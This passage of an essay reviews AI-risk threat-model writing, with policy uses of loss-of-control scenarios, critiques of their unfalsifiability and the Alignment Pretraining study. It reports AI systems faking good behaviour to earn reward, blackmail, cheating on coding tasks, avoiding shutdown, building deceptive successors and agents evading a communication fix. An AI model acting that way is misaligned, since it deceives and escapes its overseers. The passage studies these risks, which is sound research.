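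The survey has other limits. Its scenarios overlapped, and at least one respondent wasn't sure whether to count a disaster that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. Its authors said they would do many things differently if they ran it again. The survey also predates Critch's stories, Yudkowsky's list and Cotra's essay. It can't show whether *What failure looks like* persuaded outsiders, because nearly everyone it reached already worked on AI safety or governance. The older surveys that Scott Alexander described in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* covered broader groups of AI experts, but asked instead how likely a catastrophe was.

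### Turning stories into policy analysis

By 2025, policymakers were writing rules about *loss of control*, which roughly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The term appears in a California law, a bill in the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the definitions differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research tried to clarify the term in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, partly by collecting disasters that people had already described.

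They reviewed 130 works for passages that explained how an AI could cause some outcome, either in a detailed narrative or a detailed argument. These two forms are much the same as the failure stories and conceptual threat models on the forums. Forty of the scenarios fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate what it would cost.

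They converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100. A disaster costing *D* dollars scores 100 × log(*D*)/log(550 trillion). The table includes four of the 12, with scores calculated from the published costs.

| Scenario | Outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, deadly ending | Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| Production web, worst case | Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
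| Production web, best case | People shut it down, followed by decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI hacks into banks, from a DeepMind paper | The AI steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | 64 |

The researchers called extinction *strict* loss of control. They classed the production web's best case and the bank theft as *bounded* loss of control, meaning a disaster that people can eventually contain. Anything costing less than about $1.4 billion, a score of 62, was only a *deviation*, a threshold they took from an American government assessment of national risks. None of the 12 scenarios fell below that threshold, so they argued that today's smaller mishaps shouldn't count as loss of control.

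The cost estimates are rough. For extinction, the researchers averaged the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000. For the production web, they assumed a 15% fall in world output, as in the first three years of the Great Depression, and said this was probably far too low for a story about decades of hardship. Because the scale is logarithmic, extinction scores only 10 points more than the milder production web, even though its estimated cost is about 33 times as high.

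A graph in the playbook plots how severe each disaster is against how hard it is to stop, but the researchers used the same cost estimate for both, so the second axis adds no information. They also gave every extinction story the same estimate, whether humanity dies from biological weapons or because machines used up its water. A story needed a detailed chain of causes to get into the sample, but after that the researchers used only its ending.

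The practical advice doesn't depend much on the stories. Stix and colleagues recommended keeping AI out of some high-stakes settings and restricting its access and permissions. They chose these measures because researchers hadn't agreed on which abilities would make an AI dangerous. The stories helped them show how large the problem might be and sort it into categories.

Stix and colleagues left *What failure looks like*, *AGI Ruin* and Cotra's takeover essay out of their bibliography. They listed more formal versions instead, including the paper by Ngo and his co-authors and Carlsmith's report. They took the production web from a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell, although Critch had first told the story on LessWrong. The exception was *AI 2027*, which they cited directly from its own website.

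The need to put a price on each danger also affected which ones stayed in the analysis. *Gradual Disempowerment* is on the reading list, but the researchers left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. It is much easier to estimate the cost of a plague than of people slowly losing influence, so Part I of *What failure looks like* would have been hard to include even if it had been a peer-reviewed paper.

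### Readers in government

Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month, Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies* (Douthat). Vance said he hadn't listened to the Kokotajlo interview but had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

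In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critic argued that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely. He thought the race with a Chinese company took up so much of the plot that ordinary readers would conclude America had to win. One commenter replied that Washington had seen new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was a real achievement that Vance didn't dismiss a pause out of hand.

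The commenter has a point about Washington, but Douthat brought up the pause. Vance's answer shows that he had read the scenario and could discuss its subject. Nobody can tell whether the scenario changed his view without knowing what he would have said before reading it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about imminent AGI, thought AI 2027 had greatly influenced policy. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (Marcus), he wrote that many of its talking points had turned up in Washington. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo moved his dates back. (Kokotajlo's team has since moved them forward again.) Krishnan was evidently paying attention, but the similar talking points are weak evidence of influence because AI companies, as Marcus complained, also wanted people to believe that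 AGI was close.

The *AI 2027* team seemed to think it hadn't won over the government. In July 2026 it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, including a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it was still worth recommending the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

Politicians were also getting similar warnings from elsewhere. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn about rogue AI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that warnings from a researcher resigning from Anthropic jolted some lawmakers in September 2026. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*,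 a news story on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, connects this bill with OpenAI's disclosure of a real incident.

An essay's influence is also hard to separate from its author's reputation. On the day *AI 2027* came out, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, which urged policymakers to absorb the scenario's message (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The group noted that the scenario's team included a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier predictions had held up well. Those predictions came from Kokotajlo's forum post *What 2026 looks like*, so the post was part of his reputation. But his time at OpenAI would have helped him get a hearing in any case.

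In Cotra's case, the essay's influence is even harder to separate from that of her other work. Senator Bernie Sanders invited her to brief senators privately on 16 September 2026, with Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* described her as an independent researcher who had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and didn't mention her essay. Her argument about AI systems seizing control of their rewards may have helped qualify her to investigate the attack, but by September reporters were identifying her by her role in the investigation.

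## Criticism of the essays as a form of argument

Pope, Kosoy and Davidson disputed particular claims in the essays, such as how closely AI training resembles evolution. Other critics object to the essays' form of argument. They say that nobody can test the claims, that there is no agreed text of them, and that most of the people who vouch for them belong to one small community. A newer complaint is that AI models are trained on such writing and may come to behave like the machines it describes.

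### Can anyone test the arguments?

Barnett and colleagues made the best-known version of this complaint in November 2025, in their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, and they began their reply by acknowledging that critics expect their work to destroy the world. Their obvious interest in the answer is a good reason to check their reasoning, but not to dismiss it.

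"Unfalsifiable stories of doom" sets a more reasonable standard than its title suggests. It calls for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, without requiring Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. It reports that the chapter with their book's main argument for misalignment contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but practically no research on real models. It compares their method to theology because both involve reasoning at length about extremely powerful beings that nobody has observed.

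The book's online appendix lists real misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares took these cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human behaviours. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, S.K. pointed to a stranger case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it. S.K. added that human drives would not be reassuring, since people have committed genocide. Neither side had said beforehand what would count as an alien drive, so each could interpret the cases to suit its own view.

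Barnett and colleagues disagree more seriously with Yudkowsky and Soares about what an AI's good behaviour shows. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could make any kindness look suspicious. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence.

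The cookie example works because people have known many colleagues, and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with very capable AI, so the two sides start from different probabilities. S.K. also noted that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a model that aimed to take over would gain nothing by trying.

Some tests are much more informative than others. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model behaves well only to earn reward. If such a model would pass an ordinary safety test 95% of the time and a sincere model would pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers the observer's estimate only to about 29%. Now suppose researchers instead change what the model believes its grader wants, and that a reward-seeking model would change its behaviour to match 80% of the time and a sincere model 10% of the time. The estimate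 then rises from 30% to about 77% if the behaviour changes, and falls to about 9% if it doesn't.

These numbers are invented, but the experiment on OpenAI's o3 was a test of this more informative kind. Researchers could therefore test part of Cotra's argument four years after she published it. That weakens the charge against threat models in general, though not against those that make no such intermediate claim.

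A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay argued that many claims about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical. The commenter reasoned that if a person can think of a way for a model to fake good behaviour in training, a capable enough model could think of it too, even if present models can't. The commenter also complained that when researchers demonstrate bad behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy.

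Arguments about systems that don't exist yet can be sound. An engineer can show that a bridge design will collapse before anyone builds it, but does so using measurements of how steel behaves. Barnett and his co-authors were asking for comparable evidence about AI. Working out a deceptive strategy shows that deception is possible, but showing that training will probably produce it requires something like the engineer's measurements.

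Their optimism is also a prediction about future systems. They expected developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as OpenAI had done from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They compared future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but can't take over the world. They argued that people will have time to correct mistakes while AI is at that stage. That is plausible, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate within days of a fix, so releasing and patching may not always work smoothly.

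*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an EA Forum post, accepts that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but denies that this makes them wrong. This seems right, but if no observation before a catastrophe could lower a writer's estimate, that writer has little basis for near-certainty. The objection therefore applies most strongly to Yudkowsky and much less to Christiano, who said in 2023 that if the problem was real, he expected experiments to give clear evidence of it before a catastrophe.

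Stories can't make up for missing evidence, because the writer decides what happens in them. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk and summarised most of the book's chapters in a sentence or two each. S.K. summarised the fourth chapter as saying that an AI's goals will at best correlate with what training reinforced, a claim researchers can investigate in real models.

One can check other essays the same way, by removing the story and seeing what is left. Cotra's essay loses little, because Alex and Magma are mostly convenient names for a model and its developer. Critch's essay on the production web loses more, because his stories were the main support for his claim that the process is robust.

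### No standard text

Barnett and his co-authors also complained that they had "no standard argument to respond to". A critic can answer one text and then be told that the real argument is somewhere else. When Pope replied to Yudkowsky's podcast interview, for instance, Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't answered the list instead.

Some authors also clarified important points in the comments, as Christiano did about "influence" and Cotra did about what models would value. Readers who skip the comments can easily misunderstand both essays.

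Two commenters on the Mechanize essay disagreed about how hard a critic should look for the best version of an opposing argument. One, who was fairly convinced by the case for AI doom but thought the book presented it poorly, said that scholars routinely read several texts and answer the best version. The other replied that the book was supposed to be the authors' most careful and up-to-date statement, so a reviewer could reasonably rely on it. Specialists compare versions of an argument in Aristotle, but few people do so for living writers who have just published a summary. A critic who improves an argument before answering it may also refute a view that nobody holds.

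The second commenter has the stronger argument about the book. But Barnett and his co-authors set out to answer a whole community, and they could have addressed clearer arguments that are harder to dismiss than a book of parables, such as Carlsmith's six premises or the peer-reviewed paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* treats the variety of arguments as normal in a field that has not settled on its basic ideas, but still takes the disagreement as a reason to be wary of assigning high probabilities to doom. This wariness is sensible, because if several people reach the same conclusion through incompatible arguments, at least some of their reasoning must be wrong, even if the conclusion is right.

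The sceptics have no standard text either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously argued against worrying about existential risk. Critics had mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Writers on both sides also used words such as "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining whether the terms differed in meaning.

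Swoboda and his co-authors reconstructed three popular objections as numbered premises. One of the co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. One objection is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, partly by creating hype and attracting investment. They found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. The numbered premises give readers specific claims to dispute. But the team said they were not trying to reproduce any particular critic's view, so critics could reply that the refuted arguments are not theirs.

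Defenders of the forums can reply that public comments expose errors quickly and leave the disagreement on record. This worked well for *AI 2027*. Outside critics found faults in its code within months of publication, and the team corrected the faults and paid the critics. Those critics could run the code, but someone who doubts a step in Cotra's reasoning can usually only offer a different intuition.

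A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts*, a forum discussion about how to review alignment research, was unenthusiastic about extending the LessWrong Review to the Alignment Forum. He thought comments on the two sites didn't engage very well with details, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of papers. *Against EA community received wisdom* makes a related case for peer review, arguing that decision-makers need an institution to judge technical work because they lack the time, and often the ability, to judge every piece themselves. Academic disciplines have adopted peer review for this purpose, and governments use it when they can.

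An official who opens Cotra's essay finds 95 comments but no guide to which objections succeeded, and nobody is responsible for drawing a conclusion from them. Although people who worry about AI can't all be expected to agree on one text, readers can reasonably want each essay to include its author's own corrections, and a dated note at the top would often be enough.

### A community that checks its own work

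Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues studied the people behind much of this writing in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined how the community develops and spreads ideas through online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and take a job at an AI company, and could then write or judge later essays.

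Ahmed put the criticism more bluntly in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said that researchers post work on forums without peer review and that others build on it very quickly because the subject feels so urgent. She also said the community had created its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, which supplied material to journalists and policymakers.

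The history of the essays fits parts of this account. Ngo assigned Christiano's essay to newcomers, and Open Philanthropy employed both Cotra and Carlsmith and chose the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. So some of the best evidence about the essays' claims, including the Hugging Face investigation that Cotra joined, comes from an organisation with close ties to their authors. The evidence may be good, but outsiders can reasonably want someone without those ties to check it.

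The same few donors also support much of the field. Transformer reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

AI safety researchers who publish at conferences remain largely isolated from researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination by algorithms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Over 80% of collaborations were within one field or the other, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

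Academic researchers overlook the forums in turn. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer reviewed, and found much practical work on present systems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried that treating AI safety as a campaign against existential risk would exclude researchers with other interests and lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures.

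The review is good evidence that much safety research has little to do with existential risk. But its search ended on 1 November 2023, and it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it acknowledged were central to some communities, so it can't show whether forum essays are better or worse than the papers it covers.

Members of the community can fairly answer that they often disagree with each other. Ahmed uses prize competitions as one of four examples, but Open Philanthropy gave first prize in its contest to Pope's attack on one of Yudkowsky's favourite arguments. It also published reviews of Carlsmith's report that disagreed enormously about the risk.

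Academic publishing also has faults. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Introducing the issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued that a small group of industrialists seems to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications, according to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024).

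These replies show that the community isn't uniform. They don't show how much weight outsiders should give to its members when they do agree. Suppose 20 people estimate the same risk, and each person's error has a correlation of 0.5 with everyone else's because they have read the same essays and talk to the same people. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

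*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. For these 20 people, that is about 1.9. Even a thousand of them would be worth no more than two independent people.

Nobody has measured how correlated LessWrong users' judgements are, but the correlation is unlikely to be zero. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a LessWrong post on how people there discuss AI risk, reports that about 57% of the site's members work in computing, 67% are atheists and 64% favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. A few well-informed outsiders could therefore add more than another hundred regular users.

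*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight rules for the field. Researchers would have to match the strength of their claims to their evidence, label conjecture, and have at least one independent team try to break any major safety result. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie was the only rater, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, the result suggests that turning an essay into a paper doesn't lead to independent verification.

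Navaie's rules are for research papers, but some of the essays would do quite well on them. Christiano said how much more pessimistic his 2021 story was than what he actually expected, and Cotra stated her assumptions at the start. The forums also display criticism below each post, which is close to Navaie's proposal to publish critiques alongside the main paper. Yudkowsky's list would do badly on the rule about matching confidence to evidence. None of the essays could pass a replication test, since they contain no experiments. The lack of independent checking is a weakness, but much of the peer-reviewed work on alignment may share it.

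### Could the essays make AI behave worse?

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including descriptions of how AI systems behave. In 2025 the alignment researcher Alex Turner wrote about *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which models become less aligned because their training data contains many descriptions of misaligned AIs. Developers train a model further before releasing it, but this may not fully remove what it learned earlier. A 2025 study found that models resist such training and tend to drift back towards their earlier behaviour.

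In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed only in its content about AI. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One model learned from ordinary data. Another learned from the same data with most discussion of AI removed, along with unfriendly portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary data plus artificial documents, equal to about 1% of the total. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

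The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do. Each question offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would be useful for many goals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In the question based on Agent-4, the model can build a successor that follows the developers' specification, or one that keeps the model's own values and only appears to follow the specification.

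The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the lesson carried over to new situations.

| Training data | Misaligned choices in covered situations | Misaligned choices in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
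| Ordinary, plus AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data clearly reduced misaligned answers, so what models read about AI affects their answers. But a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% suggests a weak preference for good behaviour more than a strong tendency toward bad behaviour. Adding billions of tokens about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by only six percentage points in situations the added text covered and had no effect in new ones. Adding examples of AIs behaving well had a far larger effect, which extended to new situations.

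All four models then received the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

Surprisingly, the model given text about misbehaving AIs throughout its early training now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as a 2025 study of undesirable text had proposed. But when they added the bad examples in other ways, they did find harm that lasted through the further training, so the timing of the examples may matter.

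The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of threat-model essays. The filter removed about 46 billion tokens of general text, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI. LessWrong's threat-model collection holds about a hundred posts. If each had 50,000 tokens, including comments, the collection would be about 1/9,000 of the removed text. Films, novels and news reports probably matter much more, though some news reports repeat the essays' arguments.

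Withdrawing the essays would therefore probably do little to improve models, and it would deprive people of the arguments. Tice and his co-authors, for example, said that the writings of Turner, Carlsmith and two others inspired their work, and that their paper would not exist without those writings.

Adding good examples is a better option for developers. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the models' early training, the misalignment rate after the further training was 15%, compared with 13% when they added them throughout. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of ability, a modest but not negligible drop.

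Many of the helpful documents showed an AI considering a harmful action, then rejecting it and explaining why. Failure stories mostly lack such a character, and a writer could include one without making the danger less clear to human readers.

The case for caution is stronger for technical details. Tice and his co-authors warned that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help models infer when someone is watching. *What failure looks like* contains little such detail, but a post on the weaknesses of a particular monitor might contain a lot. Developers could leave such posts out of their training data, and people could still read them.

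The models were small by 2026 standards, and the researchers trained each version only once. A model's choice between two written answers also reveals little about what an AI agent would do over several days of work. The researchers also didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now rely on for reasoning models. That training is a likelier reason than stories about bad AI for o3 becoming more sensitive to its grader. Good examples also failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations.
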